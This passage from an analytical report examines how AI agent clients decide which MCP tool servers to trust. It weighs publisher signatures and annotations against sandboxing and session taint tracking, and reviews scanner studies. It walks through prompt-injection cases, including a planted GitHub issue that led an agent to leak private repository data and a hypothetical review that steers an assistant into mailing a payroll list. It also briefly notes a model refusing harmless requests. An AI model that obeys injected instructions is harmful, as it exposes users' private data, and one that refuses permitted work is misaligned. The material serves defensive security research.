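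Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, which let developers choose how strictly to isolate an agent according to "the nature and risk of the workload". A coding assistant might get light isolation that keeps it fast. For agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code, Microsoft is planning small virtual machines. In the decision rule's terms, this grades isolation mainly by L, the possible loss, whereas the 2025 requirements concentrated on who published the server. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reports that the containers became generally available in October, with rules that administrators can set through Microsoft's Intune management service to follow "soon".

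### Why a server cannot vouch for itself

If clients need to know which servers to trust, it may seem natural to add a field for that to the protocol. A proposal known as SEP-1487 would add an annotation called "trustedHint". (SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal, the document through which people suggest changes to the protocol.)

However, this annotation would come from the server itself, like the others. The label adds little if the client already trusts the server, and the client has to ignore it otherwise. Malicious publishers would have the strongest reason to use it. Only a label marking the server as untrustworthy would be credible, because a publisher gains nothing by falsely applying that label to its own server.

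The Model Context Protocol maintainers have suggested tests for new annotations that lead to a similar conclusion. One is whether an annotation is useful even if it isn't trusted. Another is whether it is useful only if it is true. If so, the maintainers think it belongs in the systems that authorise or run the tool, where software can enforce it.

A broader proposal, SEP-1984, would add annotations for governance and user interfaces. It is less circular, because a company could use the extra labels on servers it already trusts for other reasons. Jonathan Hefner, one of the maintainers, raised a different objection to an early draft, writing that it was "not clear to me exactly how a client would behave differently". If the labels didn't change any decisions, they would only add work for people writing servers.

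Neither proposal has become part of the protocol. In March 2026, the maintainers listed SEP-1984 as a draft and SEP-1487 at the earlier "proposal" stage. The following month, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to discuss annotations. The group's initial agenda included SEP-1984 but not SEP-1487. As of late November, neither appeared in the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals.

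The group can recommend changes but cannot sponsor a proposal. Under the current Model Context Protocol rules, a proposal needs the backing of a working group or of the Core Maintainers, who decide what enters the specification. It also needs a working prototype and votes from more than half of the Core Maintainers. If it has no sponsor after 180 days, it becomes dormant and its discussion closes, though its author can revive it by finding a sponsor.

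The Model Context Protocol maintainers plan to release the next version of the specification on 30 March 2027. Under their new schedule, every proposal must be final two and a half months before a release, which means mid-January. A proposal that had not been accepted by late November would have about seven weeks to get through review, the vote and the drafting of the specification text. The following release, due on 28 September 2027, is the more realistic target for any new annotation.

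Companies that control both the client and the server do not have to wait. Tool definitions have a field called "_meta" that accepts custom labels, and a company can program its client to act on them. The maintainers recommend this as a way to test an idea before proposing it for the protocol. Other companies' clients will ignore labels they do not recognise.

For everyone else, the evidence has to come from a third party. OpenAI's directory already checks whether publishers have labelled their tools correctly. Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* promotes the company's own product as a way to base policies on "structured, verified tool metadata". Despite that commercial interest, it makes sense for publishers to write the labels and for outsiders to check them.

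### Who sets the tiers

No single party has all the information the decision rule requires. A registry operator or security company sees many servers, so it can best estimate p. The user or employer knows how much harm a deleted database or leaked document would do, which is L. The maker of the client can measure how often users catch harmful requests and how long prompts take. If any one of them fixes a single set of tiers, it will have to guess some of these values.

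In a workable division of labor, outside reviewers would supply evidence about servers, and users and administrators would decide what each level of evidence permits. A hospital could then require a prompt for every vendor server that handles patient records, while a hobbyist could let the same servers run freely. However, publishers would face different rules in different places. Most individuals would probably keep their client's defaults, so in practice the companies that make clients and operating systems would still set the tiers for most people.

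Those companies have interests of their own. Microsoft decides which certificates Windows accepts, sets the registry's requirements and supplies servers that are in the registry from the start. The arrangement is easier to defend because Microsoft contains its own servers like everyone else's. An independent publisher might still want a way to appeal and to know each tier's requirements in advance, since published requirements are much easier to contest than a score with undisclosed weights.

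A badly designed system hurts new publishers most. If a tier depends on popularity, an honest newcomer cannot reach it without users, and the extra prompts may drive users away. Identity requirements are easier to meet. On Windows, Microsoft's *Register an MCP server from an app with package identity* requires production releases to use a certificate from Microsoft's trusted root programme, which a publisher can obtain in time to qualify with its first version. Microsoft also lets publishers give an existing application a package identity without converting all of it to the new format. Meeting these requirements still takes time and money, which a company can spare more easily than a student who writes a free tool.

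A certificate shows who the publisher is but not how its server will behave, so a client might also want a record of good conduct. If n independent calls have all been harmless, the client can be 95% confident that the chance of harm per call is below about 3 divided by n. Showing that a server is below the 1 in 2,500 threshold in the earlier example would therefore take about 7,500 harmless calls. A popular server could reach that in a day, while one written for a small team might take years.

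For a tool that could cause a $50,000 loss, the threshold was 1 in 250,000, and the same calculation requires 750,000 harmless calls. Even that many would not be convincing, because the calculation assumes future calls will resemble past ones. A patient attacker can behave well until the client relaxes its rules, or buy a server that someone else ran honestly. Good conduct is therefore a reasonable basis for dropping prompts on low-stakes calls, where a newcomer could start with few restrictions anyway. For the most dangerous tools, the client should probably keep prompting the user, however long the publisher's record.

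## The view that every server should be contained, whatever its origin

Even a publisher with a perfect record does not write everything its server returns. Signatures, reviews and years of good conduct can justify trusting the server to behave as labelled, but they give the client no information about text the server returns from other people.

Supporters of containment conclude that a client should limit what every server, and the model using it, can do, whoever the publisher is.

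### The GitHub case

The best-known example involves GitHub's official server. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrated it in May 2025. The user had several private repositories and a public one containing a simple game. Anyone can file an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public GitHub repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for an AI agent.

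The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The model read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed code change on the public repository. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow".

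Invariant Labs sells products that guard against such attacks, but its diagnosis is persuasive. The server's code had no flaw, and GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server alone. The server would have passed every check of origin because it really was GitHub's.

GitHub has since made the attack harder. Since August 2025, its remote server has blocked tool calls that would expose credentials in public repositories, although GitHub (2025) warns that this does not stop leaks of other data. The check would probably have missed a salary, which is not a credential. In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server removes invisible characters and other hidden text by default. This makes it harder to hide instructions from human readers, but a model can still follow visible ones.

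GitHub also added an optional "Lockdown mode", which in public repositories shows the agent only content from people who have permission to change the code. This would have stopped an outsider's issue from reaching the model. But a maintainer who wants an agent to sort bug reports from the public cannot use this mode, because it hides those reports.

Lockdown mode has itself had a flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), when one running copy of the server handled several users over the web, it used the first user's credentials for everyone's lockdown checks. Docker explains in its entry on the flaw that the server could therefore pass an outsider's text to the model.

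Models have become better at ignoring planted instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates email, banking, travel planning and similar work. With no added defence, 0.2% of attacks that planted instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1% of attacks that planted misleading data. A filter designed to spot hostile text detected none of the 108 data attacks. An agent that ignores planted instructions can therefore still act on false data, which is one reason supporters of containment prefer firm limits to better detection.

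### Why the risk belongs to the whole session

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) observes that GitHub's server alone supplied all three parts of the trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft but not every kind of harm, since an attacker can delete files without a way to send data out.

Data can leak by routes that are easy to overlook. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by loading an image or requesting a web page, because the address can carry the data. When researchers find such an attack in a finished product, the vendor usually closes that route, but no vendor can do this for a user who has combined tools from several companies.

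Suppose an office manager connects three servers to an assistant:

| Server | Reads private data | Reads strangers' text | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's payroll server | Yes | No | No |
| A server that reads supplier reviews from one website | No | Yes | No |
| A mail server that can only send | No | No | Yes |

The manager asks the assistant to compare reviews of cleaning companies with what the company pays its own cleaners, then mail a summary to the director. One review contains an instruction to send the full payroll list to an outside address, and the assistant follows it.

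The attack needs all three servers. The review server passes the attacker's text to the model, the payroll server provides the salaries, and the mail server sends them out. Without the payroll server, the attacker could still make the model send mail, but could not get the salaries. All three servers may be honest, signed and well reviewed, and the first two can truthfully label their tools read-only. But if the review server could open any web address, the attacker could also use it to send out the salaries, and the attack would work without the mail server.

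A client that grades servers one at a time would detect no problem here. Registries cannot practically check combinations in advance either, since the official registry's 21,643 servers form about 1.7 trillion possible sets of three. The client is better placed to check them because it has access to the list of connected servers and to what the model has already read. The Model Context Protocol maintainers likewise treat this risk as a property of the session rather than of any one server.

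The protocol's existing annotations are a poor guide to such combinations. Dumbris points out that none of them marks a tool that reads sensitive data, and that the open-world label covers both reading outside text and sending information out. A client therefore cannot use the labels to determine which part of the trifecta an open-world tool supplies.

### Limits on files, networks and accounts

A sandbox restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach. VS Code users turn on sandboxing for each server in a configuration file that uses the editor's own format. They can then list the folders the server may write to, the folders it may not read or change, and the internet domains it may contact. A rule covering the whole configuration file can also keep every sandboxed server out of a sensitive folder, such as the one holding login keys.

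These settings work only for local servers on macOS and Linux. VS Code's reference describes how to block a server from reading specific folders, but not how to let it read only specific folders, so a user presumably has to remember to block every sensitive folder.

Turning on the sandbox for a server in VS Code also turns off the prompts to approve its tool calls, on the grounds that the server runs in a controlled environment. This makes sense for a server that formats files in one project folder, where the sandbox limits the damage. It makes much less sense for the office manager's mail server. The sandbox restricts the server's program but must let it contact the mail service, so the model can mail the payroll list to anyone without a prompt that would let the manager check the model's choice.

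Windows instead isolates servers that meet its requirements by running them under the separate agent account. Microsoft says a server running this way can start programs and use that account's files and settings, but cannot open the user's files without permission. A malicious server that tries to delete the user's documents as it starts should therefore fail unless the user has already granted access.

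But contained servers can still use the internet, and they share any file access that the user grants to the client. A malicious server with that access doesn't need to trick the model, because it can read the files and send them itself.

Neither system would have prevented the GitHub attack. The private repositories were on GitHub's machines, and the model leaked the information through tool calls that the server was supposed to accept. A better defence would have been to give the agent credentials that could open only the public repository, so that the model had no private information to leak.

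The protocol can make it difficult to offer such narrow access. Sam Morrow (2025), in *SEP-1862*, describes the problem from GitHub's side. A tool that reads both public and private repositories has to request access to both from the start, even if the user only wants public ones. Morrow's proposal would let a client ask the server, before a call, what the tool would do with that call's arguments. A later extension could report the access each call needs. The proposal became a draft in February 2026.

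A company can also put a program between the agent and its tools to enforce rules on what passes through. Invariant Labs suggests a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session, which would have blocked its own attack. The rule would also block an honest request to copy a fix from one repository to another. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a system that removes forbidden records from a tool's results before the model sees them. The system treats the model as untrusted but still relies on the data connector and the person who writes the data policy, so someone has to choose both well.

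### Tracking what the session has read

Permanent limits stop some useful work, so a client could tighten its rules only when a session becomes risky. In a simple version, the client sets one flag when the model reads private data and another when it reads untrusted content. Once both are set, the client requires approval for any action that could send data out. In the GitHub case, it would have required approval before the model published the private information.

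Mozilla's source code for Firefox includes flags for private data and untrusted input, and no later tool call can clear these flags. When the model requests several calls in the same turn, the same flags apply to all of them. This is reasonable because the model chose those calls before it received any of their results.

Microsoft has built a more detailed, still experimental version called FIDES into Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or "user identity", the most sensitive level. When the agent combines several pieces, the result takes the strictest label on each scale. Developers can forbid a tool from running after the agent has read untrusted content, or set the most sensitive level of data that a tool may handle.

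In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a hostile issue that tells it to publish a file of secrets. The issue is untrusted but public. The file has a private label, so the whole session becomes private when the agent opens it. When the agent then tries to post a public comment, the software blocks the call or asks the user, depending on the developer's settings, even if the model hasn't recognised the attack.

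By default, FIDES also shows the main model a placeholder instead of untrusted text. A second model, with no tools, can read and summarise the text. The summary is still untrusted, because a hostile document can influence it.

FIDES cautiously treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted by default, but it also treats that output as public, which leaves a significant gap. If a developer forgot to label a payroll tool's output, a rule against publishing private data would not stop the agent from posting salaries, though a rule against acting on untrusted content might. Microsoft also acknowledges that the tracking can be too strict. Once an untrusted issue enters the session, everything that follows counts as untrusted unless someone removes that issue.

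### SEP-1913 and labels on results

FIDES depends on each developer to label the tools in an agent. SEP-1913, a proposal from employees of GitHub and OpenAI, would let MCP servers send such labels with their results. A server could mark data as private, rate its sensitivity as low, medium or high, name its source, indicate whether it came from the open world and report suspected malicious activity. If a search returned both public and confidential documents, the server could label each one separately.

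The client would carry these labels forward through the session. Sensitivity could rise but never fall, a yes-or-no label would stay on once any result turned it on, and the list of sources would grow. The table applies these rules to the office manager's request.

| Step | Label on the new result | Label on the session afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read payroll | High sensitivity, private, from payroll | High sensitivity, private, from payroll |
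| Read reviews | Low sensitivity, open-world, from reviews | High sensitivity, private, open-world, from payroll and reviews |
| Send mail | None yet | The client sees private data and outside text, so it asks first |

The payroll data keeps its high rating despite the low rating on the reviews. A client could enforce a rule such as "ask before private data leaves the company" even though the two results came from different publishers.

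The labels still come from the servers. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, the developer gyorgy argues that a server that lies about its tools can lie about its results as easily. If the review server left out the open-world label, the session would look free of outside text, and a client that waited for both warnings would allow the mail to be sent. As with labels on tools, a client has to trust the server only when the labels suggest safety, but here a missing label can suggest it too. A hostile server could also use false warnings to flood the user with prompts.

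A server built in good faith can also make mistakes. A mail server can report that a message came from outside the company, but it can't reliably detect an attack in the text. It may also fail to flag a harmless-looking attachment that contains a customer's medical history.

A client can avoid part of the problem by treating every result as untrusted by default. But if it makes no exceptions, the company's own holiday calendar can trigger the same restrictions as a stranger's web page. To make exceptions, the client needs to know which servers it can trust, so origin matters again, but for judging labels on data rather than labels on tools.

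The April 2026 charter of the Model Context Protocol's annotations group lists SEP-1913 as a draft and leaves open whether results should carry labels at all. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft has written experimental software for the proposal. His pull request, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* (kapil8811), includes a medical-clinic server with eight labelled tools and a test of whether the labels prevent leaks between agents.

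### What the defences cost

Recent experiments show that strict tracking can stop attacks but often severely disrupts ordinary work. Many test CaMeL, a research design with two models. One plans the agent's actions without seeing untrusted content, while the other reads that content but cannot act. Ordinary software tracks the data that passes between them.

*SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, which restricts each tool call to what a policy allows, let 24 attacks succeed and completed 59 tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, let four attacks succeed and completed the same number of tasks as Progent. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL and Progent to run the test, so the comparison may favour SecureClaw.

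The cost also depends on the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) measured the share of 112 tasks that agents completed with and without CaMeL.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 43.8 |

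The weakest model lost by far the most, which fits the researchers' view that better models handle the restrictions more easily. Claude Fable 5 does not fit the pattern well. In a second set of tasks, it often refused harmless requests, but among the 45 tasks it did not refuse, CaMeL lowered its completion rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

A looser setting may complete more tasks but offers less protection. In the tests with misleading data, CaMeL's strict mode stopped every attack, while its normal mode let 23.1% succeed.

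These designs work best when each tool does one well-defined thing. *INFUSE* (2026) tested adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on agents that write their own shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The CaMeL version barely changed how often attacks succeeded. The Progent version reduced useful work by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. *INFUSE* cautions that these results apply to its adaptations, not to every version of either system.

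Simpler controls in MCP-style software reduced task success less in a small test. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested two access-control systems, which blocked all ten calls that a model tried to make to attackers' operations. On 24 tasks without attacks, the systems lowered another model's average success rate by 0.13 and 0.08 on a scale from zero to one, although the margins of error for both decreases reach zero.

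Asking the user at the right moment can save much of the lost work. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that tracks data and asks for approval before an unsafe flow. In 39 of the 45 attack runs in which hostile text reached the model, the shell's first request concerned the attack. On average, the user had received 1.2 requests by the time they blocked the attack, compared with 3.5 under a standard sandbox and 4.1 under a lax one.

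When nobody was available to approve actions, Flowsh's completion rate was 35.3 percentage points lower than the lax sandbox's on knowledge tasks and 16.1 points lower on a benchmark of command-line work. A tracker can flag an action as possibly unsafe, but it often can't determine whether the user wants it anyway, so an agent running overnight would have to stop when that happened.

Better planning can reduce such stops. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, whose planner receives the security rules and uses them to plan ways of finishing the task without breaking them. Prudentia completed more tasks and relied less on people than earlier systems that enforced the same rules but didn't give them to the planner.

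*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of agents that use web browsers in which no attack succeeded and the agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. The researchers made the test demanding by letting the attacker choose the model's response whenever the model read untrusted content. But they also built the 28 websites used in the test and supplied correct labels for every part of each page.

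On the real web, SPIDES would need website operators to supply those labels. Users would list the sites whose operators they trust, and the software would treat everything from other sites as untrusted and public. They could start from a public list of reputable sites. This is a strong defence against injected text, but it still relies on judgements about origin.

### Why a mail server still needs to be trusted

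Supporters of provenance can accept all these defences and still argue that containment is not enough to decide every permission. A mail server must read the user's messages and contact the internet to work. If its publisher is dishonest, it can copy every message to a stranger without exceeding those permissions. When the server is remote, the client cannot monitor where the operator sends the data.

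Narrower permissions help up to a point. A user could give the server an account that can search messages and save drafts but not send them, and the mail service would enforce that limit even if the publisher were dishonest. The publisher could still copy what the server reads, and a user who wants mail to go out overnight has to give some server permission to send it.

Session tracking does not solve this problem either, because it controls what the model asks a server to do, and a dishonest server can misuse the mailbox without being asked. The user therefore has to decide whether this publisher should have access to the mailbox at all, and evidence about who the publisher is and how it has behaved is directly relevant.

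## Does a server's origin predict its behaviour?

Evidence about publishers helps a client only if servers from known publishers behave better than the rest. Known publishers could be less likely to build malicious servers, or less likely to carelessly leave flaws that somebody else can exploit. For example, a careless publisher who means no harm might build a search tool that passes an outsider's text straight into a database command.

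Identity checks should discourage malice by making publishers accountable, but they do much less to prevent careless mistakes. A large company may have staff who review its code, but it may also publish bigger servers, where mistakes are more likely.

The distinction between dishonest and careless publishers also affects how a client should treat a read-only label. The main risk is a dishonest publisher, because most careless flaws leave the label true. Some do make it false, as when an honest publisher labels a database tool "read-only" but a flaw lets an outsider insert a command that deletes records.

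Automatic tools often confuse insecure code with malicious code. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2025) reported that its AI code reviewer had flagged 1,408 repositories related to the protocol. The reviewer had labelled many tiny example programs "likely malicious" because they lacked basic security features, and some of the other flagged projects were demonstrations by security researchers.

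### What a signature is worth

A signal such as a signature is useful to the extent that honest servers have it more often than malicious ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one server in 1,000 is malicious, and that 60% of honest servers and 10% of malicious ones have a signature. Among a million servers, 599,400 honest ones and 100 malicious ones would be signed, so about 1 in 6,000 signed servers would be malicious.

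Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds of malice after seeing a signature = odds before × (share of malicious servers with a signature ÷ share of honest servers with a signature)

The odds that a server is malicious start at 1 to 999, and a signature multiplies them by 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or one sixth. The lack of a signature multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.40, which makes the server a little over twice as likely to be malicious as before. The table changes only the share of malicious publishers who obtain signatures.

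| Malicious servers with a signature | Chance that a signed server is malicious | Chance that an unsigned server is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 445 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 800 |
| 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 667 | 1 in 4,000 |

At 60%, the signature carries no information, and above that it becomes a warning sign. Attackers can raise this figure, and they will have a reason to if clients give signed servers more trust.

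The earlier cost example assumed that calls to a known vendor's signed server were 20 times less likely to be harmful than calls to an unknown package. For signatures alone to create a gap that large here, no more than about 7% of malicious servers could have a signature. Schipper's count of build attestations gives a rough idea of how many honest packages have one, since most packages are presumably honest, but there is no similar count for malicious servers, so their real share is unknown.

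### Comparisons between publishers

The most direct comparison of verified and unverified servers is TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*. TrendAI, which sells security software, matched the results of an earlier code audit with information collected from four directories between November 2025 and March 2026. It found security issues in 2,259 of 9,695 servers. The average number of issues did not differ significantly between verified and unverified servers, and popularity and development activity also made little difference.

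This is some evidence against treating a verification badge as proof of careful code, but it does not show that origin is irrelevant. Some directories verify a server by confirming who owns it, others by inspecting its code, and others by counting stars and visitors. A comparison that groups all these badges together cannot isolate the effect of knowing the publisher. The article's text also does not give the number of verified servers or the significance test.

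Many of the issues may not be real, either. They come from an audit that Oliveira and Fiser describe in *Hunt Them All*. An AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities in about 19,000 repositories, and a second pass cut these to just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random 2,287 of those to another agent, which kept 438. People checked the 438 and confirmed 93 as exploitable, about 4% of the random sample, but nobody checked the alerts that the last agent rejected.

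From this, Oliveira and Fiser estimate that the 19,000 repositories together contain 600 to 1,650 exploitable vulnerabilities. The later comparison includes 4,982 issues in about half as many servers, so if the estimate is right, at most a third of those issues are exploitable.

False alarms on this scale can hide a real difference. Suppose a third of the issues reported in unverified servers are genuine, and verified servers have half as many genuine issues but just as many false alarms. Verified servers would then average only a sixth fewer reported issues. If 4% were genuine instead of a third, the difference would be 2%, which a survey could easily miss.

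A newer comparison, in *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)* (Aleinikov, 2026), measures reliability using data from the directory AllMCPs, which tries to start local servers in a sandbox and connects to remote ones. The 396 official or owner-verified listings did about as well as community servers, starting 81% of the time against 82%, with uptime of 95% against 94%. Official servers were more likely to require users to log in through OAuth, at 44% against 34% for community servers. That could reflect greater care, or companies may more often connect servers to customer accounts, which need a login, while many community servers only return public information.

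These figures are no help in judging malice. If one server in 1,000 were malicious, a group of 396 would most likely contain none.

The directory SkillsIndex advises users to prefer official or verified servers, and reports that 94% of the 102 official servers in its index score at least four out of five for security. But SkillsIndex assigns the scores itself, and the figure shows an advantage for official servers only if community servers score lower.

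None of these three results is a sound test of whether origin predicts behaviour. Only the TrendAI result compares flaws between the two groups, and none compares malice.

### Faults in servers from known publishers

Well-known publishers release servers with serious faults. Oliveira and Fiser confirmed exploitable vulnerabilities in servers that the data company Dremio and the AI company MiniMax publish under their own names, which are among the busiest of the affected repositories. TrendAI also describes an unnamed commercial vendor whose servers connect AI agents to companies' financial, personnel and identity systems. Seven of the vendor's servers had 77 issues between them, including database tools that accepted hostile commands and a tool that let an agent search a company's staff directory without logging in.

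The protocol's own reference servers, which its maintainers publish as examples, have had faults too. The filesystem server is supposed to limit a model to the folders the user has listed. Two vulnerability records from July 2025, CVE-2025-53109 and CVE-2025-53110, describe ways around that limit. The maintainers have since fixed both vulnerabilities.

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault in a widely used server that controls a web browser. A hostile website could receive a private file from the user's computer if an agent opened the site, clicked its upload button and supplied the file's location. The vendor at first said the report was outside the project's security scope, then fixed the problem about two weeks later. A survey that relied on the vendor's first answer would have missed the fault.

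In *I scanned 200 popular MCP server packages. Here is what I found*, weiseer reports second-hand that a service called MCPSafe found high-severity bugs in official servers from Atlassian, GitHub, Cloudflare and Microsoft. The flaw in Lockdown mode is independent evidence that GitHub's server has had a serious bug.

These cases show that reputable publishers can release unsafe code. They cannot be used to tell whether those publishers do better or worse than others, because researchers probably examine widely used servers more closely.

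Public vulnerability records have the same bias, and researchers do not agree on how to count them. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) started with 116 records that matched the term "MCP" in February 2026 and identified 35 flaws in open-source servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 records and kept only 24, even though it also included flaws in clients and software kits. The first study found another 18 valid reports on the public issue pages of 100 server projects, which suggests that official records miss many known flaws.

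### How reliable the scanners are

Researchers can run a scanner on every server instead of relying on what people report. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 servers and got more than 37,000 of them running well enough to test. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. But when the researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners gave clearly inconsistent results.

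A scanner that flags nearly every server is of little use for comparing publishers, since almost all servers will fail whoever published them. By contrast, Schipper reports that MCP Observatory's scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. It withholds a reassuring grade from another 1,944 because it never read their source code. Schipper warns that most dashboards use the same green for servers that were checked and had no findings as for servers that were never checked. In a comparison by origin, this could make publishers that keep their code private look safer than they are.

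Part of the disagreement comes from what each scanner counts as a problem. TrendAI's audit found issues in 5,832 servers, or 60% of the total, but in 3,573 of these the only fault was a missing login. TrendAI left those out, which cut the share to 23%.

Scanners also flag legitimate capabilities as dangerous. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that one scanner often treated a server's ordinary ability to open files or run programs as a sign of compromise. Another labelled legitimately powerful tools unsafe because it assessed their descriptions instead of their code.

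Scanners make these errors more often on some servers than on others. SpiderRating's *We scanned 15,000 MCP servers. Here's where our scanner breaks down* reports that 55.5% of the scanner's alerts on security-related servers were false, about twice the rate for other servers. If companies publish more of the powerful servers that scanners misjudge, they will seem more careless than they are, even if their code is better.

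Zha and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce each reported fault in an isolated environment.

| Scanner | Faults reported | Faults confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| A language model working alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| mcp-scanner (Cisco) | 2 | 0 | 0% |

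SCAN-MCP is the researchers' own system. Its high score shows that a scanner can avoid most false alarms, but SCAN-MCP missed 43 confirmed faults that AI-Infra-Guard found. A clean report from even the most accurate scanner is therefore weak evidence that a server has no flaws.

All of those tests looked for flaws in servers that the researchers assumed to be honest. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether scanners could catch malicious servers. They generated 120, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and ran two scanners on them. Mcp-scan caught four, all with poisoned tool descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard caught more than half, including all ten with malicious start-up code.

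The test included no honest servers, so it does not measure how often the scanners raise false alarms. The researchers assembled the servers from a small stock of parts, including ten malicious tools, and real attackers may use quite different methods. AI-Infra-Guard ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so current scanners may well do better.

Evidence of origin could help with one of these failures. Neither scanner caught any of the ten servers that gave misleading information about themselves. One example in the paper is a malicious server called "official-paypal-server", which a model might choose over PayPal's real one. In separate trials with several clients and models, attacks of this general kind succeeded 94% of the time on average. The code of such a server may look ordinary, but a client with a record of PayPal's domain could detect the impostor without analysing its code.

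### What the large surveys can say about origin

The November 2026 survey by Zha and colleagues is among the largest to examine source code. SCAN-MCP analysed 10,121 servers and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. Nearly a third of the reports involved several tools on the same server. In one example, a tool blocks dangerous commands, but another can write those commands to a file, which the first tool then runs. The researchers confirmed 19 faults of this kind and could not reproduce any of them using only the last tool in the sequence, so a reviewer who tests tools one at a time would probably miss them.

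The survey groups servers by where the researchers found them, not by who published them. The five sources each average between 2.7 and 3.2 reports per repository. This suggests that the quality of a server's code depends little on its marketplace, although many servers appear in several marketplaces, which would hide part of any difference. The researchers collected the servers between April and July 2025, before the official registry opened, so the results can't be used to judge whether namespace verification makes a difference. They also assumed that every server was honest, so the survey provides no evidence about malice.

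The survey *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, August 2026) confirmed 640 live remote servers on the public internet, tested 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report to the maintainers. One was in a document-search server that accepted hostile database commands. Padilla checked all 68 by hand. The automatic tests also flagged 47 servers for "tool poisoning", which would be closer to evidence of malice, but Padilla advises readers to treat such counts as estimates.

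Padilla does not compare types of publisher, and the sample would make such a comparison difficult because the tests covered only servers that anyone could reach without logging in. 8% of the tested servers used OAuth, compared with 34% of the remote servers in AllMCPs's data. If established companies more often require a login, the survey will have missed many of their servers, and those it included may be the less carefully run ones.

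Remote servers also disappear quickly. Padilla confirmed 464 on 21 July, and 193 of them were gone three days later. Researchers who want to know who ran a server have to record the evidence when they test it, because they may not find the server again.

*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026), a smaller survey, found at least one known type of weakness in 86% of 222 repositories of servers written in Python. A weakness here is a pattern in the code that could lead to a fault, whether or not anyone could exploit it. A definition broad enough to cover most servers can hide differences between publishers, so a comparison would have to consider how serious the weaknesses are, not just whether a server has any.

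### A study that would settle the matter

A good study of careless flaws is feasible. Researchers could sample servers from four groups: companies connecting their own products, other verified organisations, individuals with verified names, and unverified publishers. They would match the groups by what the servers do, how many tools they offer and how old they are, to avoid comparing a company's cloud-management system with a hobbyist's weather tool. People who did not know who published each server would then try to reproduce its suspected faults. They would also examine some servers that no scanner had flagged, to estimate how many faults the scanners miss.

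If 23% of unverified servers had a serious fault, as TrendAI's figures suggest at face value, about 230 servers in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a lower rate of 13% in the other group.

Malice is much harder to study because it is rare. If 1 in 6,000 signed servers were malicious, as in the example, researchers would have to examine 60,000 signed servers to expect to find ten malicious ones. It would be more practical to start with servers already known to be malicious and look up what evidence of origin each had before it was exposed. Researchers would then compare these with honest servers that appeared at about the same time and did similar jobs, which would give them the two shares that Bayes' rule requires. If 10% of 200 malicious servers were signed, the margin of error on that share would be about four percentage points.

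Such a study would include only the malicious servers that somebody had caught. If reviewers trust signed servers more and check them less, signed malware will go unnoticed for longer, and signatures will seem more useful than they are. Checking a random sample of signed and unsigned servers equally closely would reveal some of this bias. Researchers would also need to repeat the study after a major client began to reward signatures.

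The most useful test for clients would check whether the tools' labels are accurate. Researchers could run tools marked read-only in isolated copies of real systems, record whether anything changed, and compare the share of false labels across the groups of publishers. A malicious server might behave well if it detected the test, so the test would catch mistakes more reliably than deliberate deception. The researchers would also have to pin each server to one version.

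## Does approval still hold after a server changes?

A mail server that a user approves in March may be running different code by April without the user having done anything, and the client may still treat it as the server the user approved. The change may be an honest update or a malicious one (a "rug pull"), and the two can look the same to the user and the client.

### What can change, and which signals would reveal it

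| What changes | Would a signature reveal it? | Would a registry listing reveal it? | Would pinning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
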